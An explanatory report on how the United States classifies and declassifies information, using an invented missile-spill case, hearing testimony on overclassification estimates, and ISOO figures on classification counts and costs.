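# Overclassification and the delay between secret harms and public knowledge

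## How the United States makes and releases secrets

Classified information is information that the United States government keeps secret because officials expect its release to damage national security. They mark it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. To see it, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know it for work. Much of it is what most people would expect, such as the names of informants, war plans and weapon designs. But the government has also classified information about harm that it did to people or exposed them to, including radiation experiments, accidents with nuclear weapons and surveillance without warrants. How long the public waits to learn of such harm depends a good deal on who can classify information and how many people must agree to declassify it.

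Most classification rules come from presidents rather than from Congress. Franklin D. Roosevelt issued the first executive order on classification in 1940, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*, and later presidents wrote their own. Barack Obama signed the current one, the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), on December 29, 2009, replacing Bill Clinton's order of 1995. It was still in force in August 2026, when the official who oversees classification cited it as the source of the rules, in the Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). A president can rewrite the order without a vote in Congress. Lauren Harper, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, counts this power among the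 system's faults and names nuclear weapons information, which has its own statute, as the main exception to it.

### Who decides that a fact is secret

The three levels differ only in how much damage an official expects from a leak. Information is Confidential if its unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage to the national security, Secret if it could be expected to cause "serious damage", and Top Secret if "exceptionally grave damage". Under the White House order, the official must be able to identify or describe the damage, and must choose the lower of two levels when in significant doubt between them. The order defines damage as harm to national defense or foreign relations but does not define "serious" or "exceptionally grave", so two careful people can mark the same page differently. Agencies do disagree in this way. Harper, writing for the Knight First Amendment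 Institute, reports that the State Department will often approve a document for release only for the CIA to overrule it.

Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information must be secret. Few people may make it: the President, the Vice President, agency heads and others whom the President designates, and officials who hold the power by written delegation. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) counted 1,661 delegations across 19 agencies: 694 for Top Secret, 963 for Secret and four for Confidential. Even that may be more than necessary, since inspectors at one agency found that none of the four officials with the authority had made a classification or declassification decision in nearly 15 years.

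Such an official can classify information only if it passes the damage test and falls into one of eight categories. These include weapons systems, intelligence sources, foreign relations and the vulnerabilities of installations. The government must also own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it.

That last condition separates classified information from a company's ordinary confidentiality. A firm chooses to keep an unreleased car design or an internal log of software failures confidential, and protects it with contracts and trade-secret law. No official has weighed the damage from its release, and no rule sets a date when the secrecy ends. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), under which anyone may request agency records and sue if refused, gives no right to a private firm's files. The firm can, however, publish them whenever it likes. This changes when a company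 works for the government, because an agency can classify what a contractor produces for it. The contractor's staff must then follow the classification rules and can't publish the material, even if their employer wants to.

Derivative classification means marking a new document secret because it repeats or restates information already classified. Most people with a clearance may do it without special authority. Nearly all classification is derivative, with more than 800 derivative decisions for every original one in 2017, the last year with figures. The writer either copies the marking from a source document or consults a classification guide, in which an original classification authority has listed which facts about a subject must be secret, at what level and for how long. In the week after Obama signed his order, the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, put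 the number of guides at more than two thousand and called them the system's detailed operating instructions.

Much therefore depends on the guides, and some of them are poor. The Information Security Oversight Office examined nine guides in fiscal year 2024 and found faults in eight. Three gave no specific reasons for classifying, or left too much of the decision to the reader. Another agency had a sound guide, but none of the employees inspectors interviewed used it. Nine guides from three agencies are a small sample, but the Pentagon is also dissatisfied with its own arrangements. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* describes a memorandum of October 5, 2026, that orders a trial of AI-aided software that could become the department's single reference for original classification decisions.

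A special access program restricts a particular class of classified information to a short list of people and adds safeguards beyond those normally required for information at the same classification level. Only a few officials may create one, chiefly the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the secretaries of State, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. Unless a statute requires the program, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules of access won't protect it. The White House order lets an agency head restrict outside inspection of the most sensitive programs to one person, the director of the Information Security Oversight Office. These limits on access and inspection leave very few people in a position to object if something goes wrong inside a program.

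Information about nuclear weapons and nuclear materials is called Restricted Data, and under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 it is secret from the moment it exists, without anyone deciding to classify it. The executive order leaves this information to the Act, and a president cannot change the Act by rewriting the order. The order also leaves to the Act a companion category called Formerly Restricted Data, which mostly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons and is still classified despite its name.

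### One report, from marking to release

In an invented example, an Air Force interceptor missile fails in flight in May 2026 and crashes at the edge of a test range, where its propellant soaks into the ground above a village's wells. An engineer writes the report, most of which concerns a flaw in the missile's seeker. One paragraph, which she takes from a CIA document marked Secret, describes the foreign missile that the target was imitating. Another paragraph records the spill.

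She must carry over the Secret marking on the CIA paragraph. The seeker flaw is new, no guide covers it, and she lacks original classification authority, so she must protect the report as if it were classified and send it to the agency with authority over the subject, which has 30 days to decide. The general who runs the program concludes that an adversary who knew of the flaw could defeat the interceptor, calls that serious damage, and classifies the information as Secret. The White House order forbids him from classifying the failure in order to hide error or prevent embarrassment, although in a case like this outsiders could not easily tell which motive he had.

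He also has to decide how long the secret will last. If he can't name an earlier date or event for ending the secrecy, the usual term is 10 years, and he may go up to 25 if the information is sensitive enough. The interceptor will be in service for decades, so he picks 25, which keeps the report secret until 2051. The report is now marked with its classification level, his name and position, the office it came from, the reason for classifying it and the date the secrecy should end.

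Each paragraph also has its own classification mark, and the one about the spill is marked unclassified. The mark does little to help the village, because the paragraph stays in a Secret report, on a network that only cleared people can use, until someone copies it into a separate document. Under the order, officials should prepare a version for wider circulation "whenever practicable", a condition loose enough that they may never do it.

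Meanwhile, people copy the secret into new documents. A budget analyst who writes a memo on the cost of fixing the seeker, repeats a sentence from the report and marks the memo Secret is doing derivative classification. If she draws on several classified sources, she must use the latest end date among them. She should also list the sources. The Information Security Oversight Office reviewed 161 classified documents in five agencies in fiscal year 2024 and found errors in 34 percent, most often a missing source list. Without the list, a reviewer in 2051 will have trouble working out whose secret the memo contains.

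The report can come out before then. Declassification, the official decision that information is no longer secret, is primarily the responsibility of the general, his successor, a supervisor with classification authority, or someone to whom the agency has delegated the power. They must declassify the information as soon as it no longer meets the standard for classification, for instance because the Air Force has scrapped the interceptor. A colleague with access who thinks the marking is wrong can challenge it. An outsider who knows enough to describe the record can file a FOIA request or ask for a mandatory declassification review (MDR), a procedure under the executive order for reviewing a specific classified record.

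According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), Congress makes the final decision on declassification under some procedures, the President under others, and the agency where the information originated for an ordinary request. Presidents can move quickly when they want something released. Defense One (2026) described a push to declassify intelligence records tied to Donald Trump's own grievances, including material that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence said showed a conspiracy used in his 2019 impeachment. Presidents have no obligation to take the same interest in records about local harms, such as those involving a village's wells.

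If no one asks for the report and no president intervenes, how long it stays classified depends on whether the Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives, decides that it has permanent historical value. If it does, a rule called automatic declassification ends its classification at 25 years unless it is exempted. The head of the agency can propose an exemption, which an interagency panel may refuse. If the report has no such value, it can stay secret until the agency destroys it.

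Even in 2051, the Air Force can clear only its own information for release. The CIA paragraph goes to the CIA in a step called referral, which lets every agency whose information appears in a record review it before release. Harper, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, considers referral the main cause of delay in historical releases. She says the National Archives can't declassify other agencies' records on its own authority, and one referral leads to more, so releases stall for decades.

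After a report is declassified, someone still has to check it for information that other laws protect, such as private medical details, and then put it where people can find it. Villagers can read about the propellant only after that, and by then the readers are more likely to be their grandchildren.

### Who watches the system

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, inspects the agencies, issues directives that bind them, and reports to the President every year. Its director can require an agency to declassify information it classified in violation of the order. The agency may appeal to the President, and the information stays secret until the appeal is decided. The office is small for its job and carried out only five on-site inspections in fiscal year 2024.

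Appeals go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP). It rules on MDR requests that agencies have refused (or, under the regulations in the eCFR, have left without a first answer for a year), on challenges from inside the government, and on exemptions from automatic declassification. The National Archives, the Pentagon, the State and Justice departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor each have one senior official on the panel, and the CIA may vote when its own information is at stake, so several of the bodies that classify information also help decide whether it stays classified. The Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-05* (2026) describes the panel, which is not a court, as a presidential body that supports the President's own authority. Only the President can overturn its rulings. In August 2026 more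 than 1,200 appeals were waiting for a decision, according to the same office.

The Public Interest Declassification Board (PIDB) advises the President and Congress on what to declassify, but has no power to release anything itself. *PIDB Executive Session Held on November 10, 2026* (brogers, 2026), a post on the board's blog, reports that five members met to discuss the Pentagon's new classification software and requests from Congress.

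### Four dates and two lags

To compare one secret harm with another, it helps to fix the same four dates for each:

1. The harm begins.
2. Someone inside the government knows of it.
3. The public learns its substance, by whatever route.
4. The government confirms it or releases the record, whichever comes first.

Two measures of delay follow, both counted from the day the harm begins:

- public lag = date the public learns − date the harm begins
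- official lag = date of confirmation or release − date the harm begins

"Substance" means enough for a stranger to understand what happened and roughly to whom. A rumor that something is wrong at the range doesn't count, and neither does a cover story. The date of inside knowledge isn't used in either calculation, but it shows whether a silence was due to ignorance or choice, since no official could have told anyone before then.

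In the invented case, the harm begins in May 2026 and insiders know of it within weeks. If a local newspaper has the wells tested in 2029 and traces the chemical to the crash, but the Air Force declines to comment until the report comes out in 2051, the public lag is 3 years and the official lag is 25. If an Air Force spokesman instead admitted the spill in 2034, the official lag would be 8 years, even if the report were still secret.

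A secret can become public long before the government declassifies it. Under the White House order on classification, an unauthorized disclosure does not declassify information, so a fact can be widely reported and still be classified Secret. An agency may also refuse to confirm or deny that records exist if their existence is itself classified. One reporter with a good source can make a secret public, but official release may require a reviewer in each agency with a stake in the record, and none of them has to work faster because of the leak.

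Declassification can also come before public knowledge. An agency may declassify a record and send it to an archive, where it sits for years before a historian reads it. In that case, the official lag is shorter than the lag in public knowledge, and declassification alone does not inform the people who were harmed.

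## What overclassification means and how it can be measured

Overclassification means classifying information that does not meet the standard, or classifying it at too high a level or for too long. People also use the word when an agency lets too few cleared people see a secret. In the invented case of the interceptor that crashed near a village's wells, the general could classify the paragraph about the spill, although it seems to contain nothing useful to an adversary. He could mark the seeker flaw Top Secret when its release would do only "serious damage", or keep it secret for 25 years when the Air Force plans to retire the missile after eight. He could also put the report in a special access program, which would keep Navy engineers building a similar seeker from hearing of the flaw.

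The Moynihan Commission, a bipartisan panel that Congress created to study secrecy, describes a real case in *Rethinking Classification*, a chapter of its 1997 report. An intelligence agency marked a memo about a "family day" for employees' relatives Confidential because the person who signed it was under cover. Without that name, the memo would have been unclassified. Columbia Journalism Review's *Unnecessary Secrets* describes papers on secret ink that were still under review when they were more than ninety years old. Intelligence agencies also used to confine certain reconnaissance images to a compartment, a restricted category with its own access list, although relatively few people in the armed forces were cleared above Secret. From 1995 the agencies issued about 95 percent of those images at the Secret level, so many more people could use them.

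These faults hurt different people. When too few officials can see a secret, the first people harmed are other officials, and Congress mostly had them in mind when it passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010. The 9/11 Commission had found that agencies' hoarding of intelligence contributed to the attacks. According to Courthouse News, the act mentions public access in passing but mostly calls for agencies to communicate better with one another. The Air Force could do that by sending the interceptor report to the Navy without telling the village anything.

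### Secrecy that hides misconduct

Section 1.7 of Executive Order 13526 bans classifying information to hide violations of law, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. An analyst can overclassify by accident, such as by copying the wrong marking, but concealment requires a motive, and officials rarely write their motives down. The order in force in 1997 required them to give a reason for each original classification decision, but the Moynihan Commission found that they could simply cite a category of information eligible for classification.

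The people with most cause to complain about a document's classification can't read it, and judges seldom help them. J. William Leonard, who then ran the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), told a hearing of the House Government Reform Committee in August 2004 that courts defer to the executive branch almost without exception. By 1997 ISOO had issued agencies only one formal report on abuse of classification, which could mean that abuse is rare or that inspectors can seldom prove it. Some of the people who mark documents may not know about the ban. In fiscal year 2024 ISOO found that one agency's training for derivative classifiers left out some of the prohibitions in section 1.7.

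A case that Representative Christopher Shays described at the 2004 hearing shows why motive is so hard to establish. A Pentagon inspector general had concluded that 40 percent of the Army's chemical warfare masks leaked. The Army disputed the finding, and the study stayed secret for six years. The soldiers who wore the masks didn't know about the problem. There was a reasonable argument for secrecy, because an enemy who knew that the masks leaked would have had more reason to use gas. But the finding was also deeply embarrassing to the Army, and an official could have classified the study for either reason.

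Representative John Tierney described to the committee what he considered a clearer abuse. Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had written to the White House accusing the Missile Defense Agency of doctoring test results. Tierney said the agency declared Postol's letter classified, then sent three agents to him with its own letter, marked Secret, which Postol said contained only public information. Tierney called this a conscious attempt to muzzle a critic. Tierney was himself a critic of the missile program and gave only one side of the dispute.

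### Guesses from 1 to 90 percent

The most quoted estimate of overclassification comes from that hearing. Shays asked four witnesses whether the share of information that the government overclassifies was closer to 10 percent or 90 percent. Carol Haave, the Pentagon's deputy undersecretary for counterintelligence and security, first said she didn't know. Shays told her that she knew more than most, and after some discussion she offered, "How about if I say 50/50?" The next day, Secrecy News ran a much firmer headline, *Half of All Secrets Are Improperly Classified, Official Says* (2004). Her remark shows that a senior official responsible for protecting secrets found 50 percent believable, but she cited no count or sample.

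The other witnesses were more careful. Leonard put the figure above 50 percent, but he meant information that may well meet the criteria for classification and still isn't worth keeping secret. He based this on his work with the interagency appeals panel, where even the files that the panel kept secret often struck him as overclassified. Those were files whose classification someone had already disputed. William Crowell, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, said the answer depends on the subject and on time. He thought officials usually classify weapons technology correctly at first, with perhaps 10 percent in error, and then keep it secret for so long that the error approaches 90 percent. Steven Aftergood, who wrote *Secrecy News*, said his access to classified information was "very limited and entirely unauthorized" and declined to guess.

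Thomas Kean, the former Republican governor who chaired the 9/11 Commission, had far better access. Blanton (2016) told Congress in *Testimony of Thomas Blanton*, citing Cox News Service, that Kean said in July 2004 that three quarters of the classified material he read should not have been classified. Kean read recent intelligence on a grave subject and had no career in classified work to defend. But he read it after the attacks, when some of it was no longer sensitive and the case for publishing it was unusually strong. Files about a single plot also don't represent other kinds of secrets, such as submarine designs or the names of informants.

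Moynihan's *Chairman's Foreword* quotes a June 1993 remark by John Kerry about older papers, the files on American prisoners and missing servicemen that he had helped to review as a senator. Kerry thought that, of thousands of documents, no more than "a couple of hundred" pages had any current importance as secrets. Because he was judging their current importance, his remark is evidence that secrets last too long, but it doesn't show that officials were wrong to classify the papers in the first place. It also can't be converted into a percentage, because he compared pages with documents. Kerry added that the secrecy more often hid "negative political information". This is an accusation of concealment from someone who had read the files, though the quotation includes no examples.

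In 1971 Erwin Griswold, then solicitor general, asked the Supreme Court to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War leaked by Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon official. Griswold's sealed brief listed 11 items that he said would do irreparable damage if disclosed, according to *The Secret Briefs and the Secret Evidence*, published by the National Security Archive, a private group that obtains and publishes declassified records. But in 1989 he wrote in the *Washington Post* that classification had more to do with government embarrassment than with national security. Thomas Blanton, the Archive's director, still cites him, and in an interview with the Archive put overclassification at 70 to 80 percent.

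Griswold's change of mind shows that a capable lawyer can confidently predict damage and later doubt it. But his example concerns only one set of papers, and some damage may never become visible, such as when a foreign official stops confiding in American diplomats. Schoenfeld (2010) rejects the popular reading of the case altogether, arguing that it is a caricature to say the affair vindicated the decision to publish.

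The people who ran the system gave much lower figures. ISOO estimated for more than a decade that agencies classified between 1 and 10 percent of documents unnecessarily. In 1995 the Pentagon's inspector general called his department's process "fundamentally sound". The Moynihan Commission contrasted these assessments with the view of Rodney McDaniel, a former executive secretary of the National Security Council, that only 10 percent of classification was for the "legitimate protection of secrets".

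Much of the gap comes from people answering four different questions, and their answers are compatible. ISOO's inspectors asked whether a document met the existing rules. In 1985 the staff of two House subcommittees reached its figure of nine-tenths by imagining new rules under which most classified material would no longer qualify. Leonard weighed the benefits of secrecy against its drawbacks, and Kerry asked whether the secrets still mattered years later.

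The measured rate of overclassification also depends heavily on whether one counts documents or words. At one intelligence agency, officials classified the entire agenda of a meeting with the Moynihan Commission because one word revealed a secret relationship. An inspector counting documents would record that agenda as correctly classified, even though nearly all of its words were harmless.

### What inspectors find in the files

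Inspectors can at least record the errors in a known number of documents. In fiscal year 2024, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) found errors in 34 percent of 161 documents, but most were marking errors, so the figure is not a rate of overclassification. Inspectors found missing source lists and faults in the block of text that names the classifier, the source of the secret and the date the secrecy should end. A document with no source list may still be properly classified. The inspectors also checked whether agencies had classified documents too highly or not highly enough, but ISOO's report gives no separate rate for either.

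Some marking errors, such as the wrong durations inspectors found, can keep information secret for longer than necessary. But the sample did not represent the government as a whole well, because four of the five agencies mainly read other agencies' secrets and produced few of their own. At one agency that reported creating hundreds of classified documents, most were replies to emails or forwarded copies.

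The faults in eight of the nine classification guides that ISOO examined also range from paperwork problems to more serious gaps. Two guides lacked a signature or the proper authority, which is a paperwork problem. Two did not state the level for every item, one did not give proper dates or events for declassification, and three did not give reasons. These gaps matter more because they leave an anxious employee to guess, and hundreds of documents may repeat the guess. However, the number of needless secrets the guides produced can't be determined from these faults.

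A few reviews measured overclassification more directly. In 1992 ISOO reviewed nearly 11,000 classified documents and judged that 1.5 percent should not have been classified and that another 1.7 percent were "questionable". GAO (2006), the auditing office of Congress, examined 111 documents from five offices around the Secretary of Defense. Its auditors questioned the classification decision in 29 of them, or 26 percent, and found marking errors in 83 percent. Pentagon officials admitted that some of the material marked Confidential or Secret was unclassified, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Pentagon Classification System Management Sloppy, GAO Says* (2006). The auditors had not drawn a random sample, so the 26 percent figure applies only to those 111 documents.

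The Energy Department did far better. According to the Center for Effective Government, it reviewed 12,000 documents between 2000 and 2005 and found only 20 misclassified, or about one in 600. The department has detailed guides and inspects its own sites often, and the result suggests that clear instructions prevent mistakes. But if a guide requires too much secrecy, a document can be classified correctly and still contain nothing worth hiding. Much of the department's material is Restricted Data, which is classified automatically, and one of the department's own study groups warned in 1997 that automatic secrecy fosters overclassification. The National Security Archive, which quotes the warning, calls nuclear secrecy reflexive.

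Two reviewers can also disagree about the same page, and one reviewer can judge it differently on different days. Blanton showed Congress two copies of a White House email that an experienced official had reviewed about a week apart. The official had blacked out the middle of one copy and the top and bottom of the other, so together they revealed the whole text. He later explained that different stories had been in the news each time. In 2016, a Pentagon office withheld parts of a 1986 paper on Soviet strategy that another office had released in full in 2010. Blanton collects such cases and picks the worst, so they don't show how often reviews conflict, but they do suggest that a percentage based on one inspector's opinion is unreliable.

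A better measurement would take a random sample of classified documents from every large agency and give each one to several reviewers who had no part in classifying it. They would judge separately whether each paragraph met the standard, whether the level and duration were right, and whether enough people had access. Reviewers would judge some documents twice, to check whether their own judgments were consistent. Nobody has done this across the government. A random sample needs a list to draw from, and Shays said in *Statement of Rep. Christopher Shays* that earlier studies failed because no one knew the full extent of the classified holdings. Lauren Harper, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in September 2026, says that reliable figures on the size of the system still don't exist. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025*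 (2026) lists overclassification as a priority but doesn't estimate it. The Moynihan Commission doubted that a precise number would help much, since it would not explain why people classify too much.

### Why people reach for the stamp

The usual explanation for overclassification is that someone who lets a real secret out can lose a clearance, a job or, in a serious case, their freedom, while someone who marks a harmless memo Secret will probably never hear of it again. The executive order does allow agencies to punish people for classifying in violation of the rules. In practice, however, the Moynihan Commission found that there was little chance anyone would trace a derivative marking to the person who made it, and that most agencies did not evaluate such people on their classification decisions. Harper proposes fining senior leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify and paying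 employees who successfully challenge a marking.

Leonard gave the 2004 hearing an example of this fear. After the train bombings in Madrid that year, a senior official gave classified details to business executives who needed them to protect their companies. The rules allowed this when lives were in danger, but the official did not know that and asked Leonard whether he would have trouble with his next polygraph test. Leonard thought the official had spoken up only because his rank gave him the confidence.

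Officials also overclassify for reasons other than avoiding blame. Some admitted to the Moynihan Commission that they had classified information improperly because they didn't trust other agencies to protect it otherwise. Secrecy also makes information look important. Moynihan recalled a 1960 poll of 1,000 Cubans, which suggested that Cubans would not rise up against Fidel Castro. The results were public and government agencies received them, but the United States still backed the Bay of Pigs invasion the next year, hoping for an uprising. Moynihan suspected that the poll would have had more influence if it had been classified.

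If people classify to avoid blame and effort, a small obstacle when they make the decision should lead them to classify less. A former official said that the National Security Council's email system helped reduce the amount of classification by requiring staff to certify whether a message needed it before they could send or print the message. The Energy Department's low error rate is also consistent with this explanation. But one official's impression is weak evidence, and disclosure is penalized less consistently than the explanation implies. Moynihan wrote that there were no sanctions for disclosure. In his account, the most senior people protected themselves by keeping delicate matters off paper, while everyone below them kept classifying documents.

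### The case for caution

Defenders of heavy classification make the serious counterargument that a harmless fact can become dangerous when combined with others. For example, the seemingly harmless paragraph about the propellant spill might give the amount of propellant left in the wreck. A foreign analyst who already knows the tank's size and the launch time could then work out how fast the interceptor burns fuel, and from that its range. For this reason, the executive order lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that meets the standard. In 1986 the government proposed a new category of protection for unclassified information because it worried about adversaries combing through databases, but it dropped the idea after a public outcry.

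The defenders can add that a wrongful release is permanent. An agency can publish next year what it withholds today, but it can't make a foreign government forget. A simple inequality shows how this justifies secrecy even when damage is unlikely. Let *p* be the chance that releasing a fact does damage, *D* the size of the damage, and *C* what everyone else loses while the fact stays secret. Secrecy is worthwhile when

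*p* × *D* > *C*

If the spill paragraph had a one in 1,000 chance of making a $2 billion weapon useless, the expected loss from releasing it would be $2 million, and a prudent official might well keep it secret if nobody needed it. But the villagers do need it, and their illness counts toward *C*. The official would take the blame for *D* and bear almost none of *C*, so he will tend to choose secrecy even when *C* is larger. Officials can therefore take a sound argument for caution much too far. Delay also does permanent harm, because later disclosure can't undo three years of drinking from a contaminated well.

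The argument from combined facts is weak because, with enough imagination, almost any fact could be said to help reveal a secret. It is most convincing when an official can name the secret that the combined facts would reveal and show that the missing fact isn't already public. The official should also ask whether releasing a summary would be enough. The villagers need the name of the chemical and the location of the wells, but the amount left in the tank could stay secret.

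The CIA once made a similar argument in court, claiming that the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary that presidents receive, was itself an intelligence method, so no brief could ever be released. The court let the agency withhold the two briefs at issue but rejected the blanket claim, according to Blanton, whose organization had brought the case. When the CIA later released many of the briefs, it blacked out one paragraph to protect sources and methods. Another copy showed that the paragraph's source was the American mission to the United Nations, quoting foreign officials in New York.

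Other cases are harder to judge. In December 2003 the government raised its terrorism alert, and Shays learned that officials feared the hijacking of planes from Europe. He told the House Government Reform Committee hearing that every member and staffer who received the briefing said they would not take such a flight, while the public heard no details. He thought withholding the details was absurd, since the terrorists already knew what they were planning. Leonard did not know the facts of the case, but the best defense he could think of was that the details might have shown the terrorists how the government found out about their plan.

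## How much is classified and what it costs

For nearly four decades, ISOO asked agencies each year how many classification decisions they had made, and published the totals. In fiscal year 2017, the last year covered, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and an estimated 49,441,512 derivative ones, according to ISOO's *2017 Report to the President*. The totals include both justified and needless secrets, so they don't measure how much the government overclassifies. They are also only a rough guide to volume, because the counting rules changed over the years.

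| Fiscal year | Original decisions | Derivative decisions | Both together | Email and other electronic documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | | | about 3.6 million | mostly left out |
| 1998 | 137,005 | 7,157,763 | 7.3 million | mostly left out |
| 2008 | 203,541 | 23,217,557 | 23.4 million | mostly left out |
| 2009 | 183,224 | 54,651,765 | 54.8 million | included |
| 2012 | 73,477 | 95,180,243 | 95.3 million | included |
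| 2015 | 53,425 | 52,778,354 | 52.8 million | included |
| 2016 | 39,240 | 55,206,368 | 55.2 million | included |
| 2017 | 58,501 | 49,441,512 | 49.5 million | included |

### 845 derivative decisions for each original one

Dividing the two figures for 2017 gives the ratio of derivative to original decisions:

49,441,512 ÷ 58,501 ≈ 845

The ratio of derivative to original decisions rises steeply with the level of secrecy. It was about 410 for Confidential information and 750 for Secret, but almost 6,900 for Top Secret, where officials made only 1,398 original decisions and other people made 9.6 million derivative ones. Many of the derivative decisions must have repeated secrets from earlier years, some of them decades old, so the ratio doesn't show how often people repeated each new secret within the year. It also varies widely over time, and was 114 in 2008 and about 1,400 in 2016, partly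 because of the new counting rules.

The ACLU (2010), a civil liberties group, pointed out that officials with original authority, who are trained in what needs protection, made only a third of one percent of classification decisions in 2009. Derivative classifiers made the rest, but they are only supposed to carry over decisions that someone else has made, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. Still, if the general in the invented missile case was wrong to classify the seeker flaw, the budget analyst who mentions the flaw in her memo will reproduce his mistake even though she follows the rules.

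Training people like her to follow instructions more exactly would therefore do little good if the instructions are bad. Reformers can do more by improving the original decisions and the classification guides, which are few enough to review one by one. ISOO took the same view in 2017, when agencies reviewed 2,865 guides, canceled 221 and consolidated 533. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images, merged all of its guides into one. For each secret, the new guide explains why the agency protects it, what damage a leak could do, and how to write about the subject without using classified information. The writing guidance matters most for outsiders because it shows employees how to produce documents that people without clearances can read.

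Better guides won't help when people ignore them or mark documents out of habit. Someone has to catch those errors in the derivative documents, and colleagues seldom try. Agencies reported 721 formal challenges to classification in 2017, about one for every 69,000 decisions made that year, and 58 of the challenges led to a full or partial reversal. Six of the main intelligence agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, reported three challenges in total.

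Agencies have done much better at reducing the number of officials with original classification authority. There were 6,721 in 1987 and 4,010 in 1997, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's (ISOO) *FY 1987 Report to the President* and *FY 1997 Report to the President*. By 2017 there were 1,867, and agencies reported 1,661 for fiscal 2024, the most recent figure. The State Department was responsible for the largest drop in recent decades. The National Archives reported that the department cut its delegations from 2,560 to 999 in 2009. ISOO believes that many of the remaining officials don't need the authority either.

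These cuts probably didn't prevent many secrets. The number of officials fell by 38 percent in 2009, but original decisions fell by only 10 percent. The next year the number of officials fell again, but original decisions rose by 23 percent. In 2017 the number of officials fell by 16 percent while their decisions rose by 49 percent. This may be partly because agencies take the authority away from people who never use it, which can't reduce the number of decisions.

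### Why the 1995 and 2017 totals don't match

By official counts, the government classified almost 14 times as much in 2017 as in 1995, but the real increase could be much smaller. Officials moved from paper to email during those years, and ISOO did not tell agencies to count decisions in every medium until 2009. The derivative total more than doubled that year. Aftergood (2010), in *Secrecy System Churned Along in 2009*, reported a record 54.8 million decisions and attributed most of the rise to the new rules. ISOO, in its *2009 Report to the President*, attributed all of it to better reporting rather than more classification.

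Nextgov's *Agencies Struggle To Count Secrets* (2010) reports that agencies were to count emails containing a new classification decision, original or derivative, and skip replies and forwards. Suppose the budget analyst emails a colleague a new summary of the seeker flaw, then forwards it to his boss, who replies with thanks. All three messages are marked Secret, but only the first should count. Before 2009, probably none of them would have been counted. Some agencies still don't seem to follow the rule, judging by the replies and forwards that inspectors found at one of them in fiscal 2024.

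ISOO expected the numbers to settle by 2011, but the derivative total climbed to 95 million in 2012 and then dropped, falling by about a third in 2015 alone. The older figures are also erratic. The total nearly tripled between 1999 and 2000, before the September 11 attacks, and then fell by 40 percent in fiscal 2003. It is hard to believe that officials produced so many fewer secrets in the year the United States invaded Iraq.

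Agencies estimate their derivative classification decisions by sampling rather than counting every document, as ISOO's *Report to the President* for fiscal 2016 explains, and ISOO found the results increasingly difficult to verify. A figure such as 49,441,512 is the sum of many agencies' estimates, so its last six digits mean very little.

The count of original decisions is more dependable, because far fewer people make them and agencies track them more closely. But it too has changed in ways that are hard to explain. It rose 66 percent in 1987, to 2,030,770, and ten years later had fallen to 158,788. Some of that fall could be real, since the Cold War ended in between. When the count reached a record low of 39,240 in 2016, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2017) welcomed the drop but cautioned against reading too much into it. An original decision written into a guide can cover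 thousands of later documents, so fewer original decisions don't necessarily mean that less information is secret.

### The end of the government-wide count

The next annual report had no totals for either kind of decision. *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019), a post on the National Security Archive's blog Unredacted, noted that the report had shrunk from 69 pages to 12. ISOO had also stopped reporting the cost of classification, the number of formal challenges and the number of pages agencies reviewed for declassification.

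Mark Bradley, then ISOO's director, gave his reasons in ISOO's *2018 Report to the President*, dated August 2019. After analyzing the agencies' submissions, he concluded that ISOO needed uniform and accurate ways to collect information, suited to how agencies now work. He said this would take several years and require help from the White House, the agencies and Congress.

There is a good case for his decision, because a bad official number can do harm when journalists and members of Congress quote it without the caveats, as they will. ISOO would also have struggled to make agencies count in the same way. FCW's *Why it's time for a major tech overhaul of the classification system* (2018) described it as an obscure office with little authority and a budget of $4 million. The government estimated that it was spending about 4,600 times that amount on classification.

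But flawed counts can still be useful if each agency makes the same errors every year. In 2017 ISOO found that many agencies used fairly consistent methods, so some trends were visible. A year earlier it had defended the derivative estimates because they showed where agencies create and keep secrets, which helped it decide where to look. ISOO could not tell whether the 49 percent rise in original decisions in 2017 was an anomaly or the start of a trend. A figure for 2018 would have helped answer that question, but ISOO didn't publish one. Publishing a count with a warning about its flaws would have been better than publishing nothing, at least until the replacement was ready.

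The replacement has still not appeared. ISOO (2025) published its report for fiscal 2024 on September 18, 2025, about six weeks after sending it to the President. The report gives the number of officials with original classification authority but not the number of classification decisions they or others made. No report for fiscal 2025 appears to have been public by early October 2026, so the latest government-wide count of those decisions is now nine years old.

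### What secrecy costs

Classification security cost the government and its contractors about $9.2 billion in 2005. Annual growth then slowed to 3.3 percent in 2006 and 4.6 percent in 2007, which ISOO described as a decline from the surge in security spending after September 11. In 2008 the total was $9.85 billion, with $8.64 billion for the government and $1.21 billion for industry. For fiscal 2017 ISOO estimated a total of $19.88 billion, with $18.39 billion for the government and $1.49 billion for industry. Only the combined 2017 figure is comparable with the earlier totals, though people often quote the government figure alone.

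Little of this money pays for deciding what should be secret. Most of it goes to protecting secrets that already exist. These were the government's estimates for 2017:

| What the money paid for | Cost |
|---|---|
| Secure computers and networks | $6.59 billion |
| Security management, oversight and planning | $5.45 billion |
| Physical security, such as guards, alarms and cameras | $2.63 billion |
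| Personnel security, including clearances | $2.14 billion |
| Training | $836 million |
| Classification management (marking, tracking, moving and destroying secrets) | $388 million |
| Protection against eavesdropping and other leaks of clues | $238 million |
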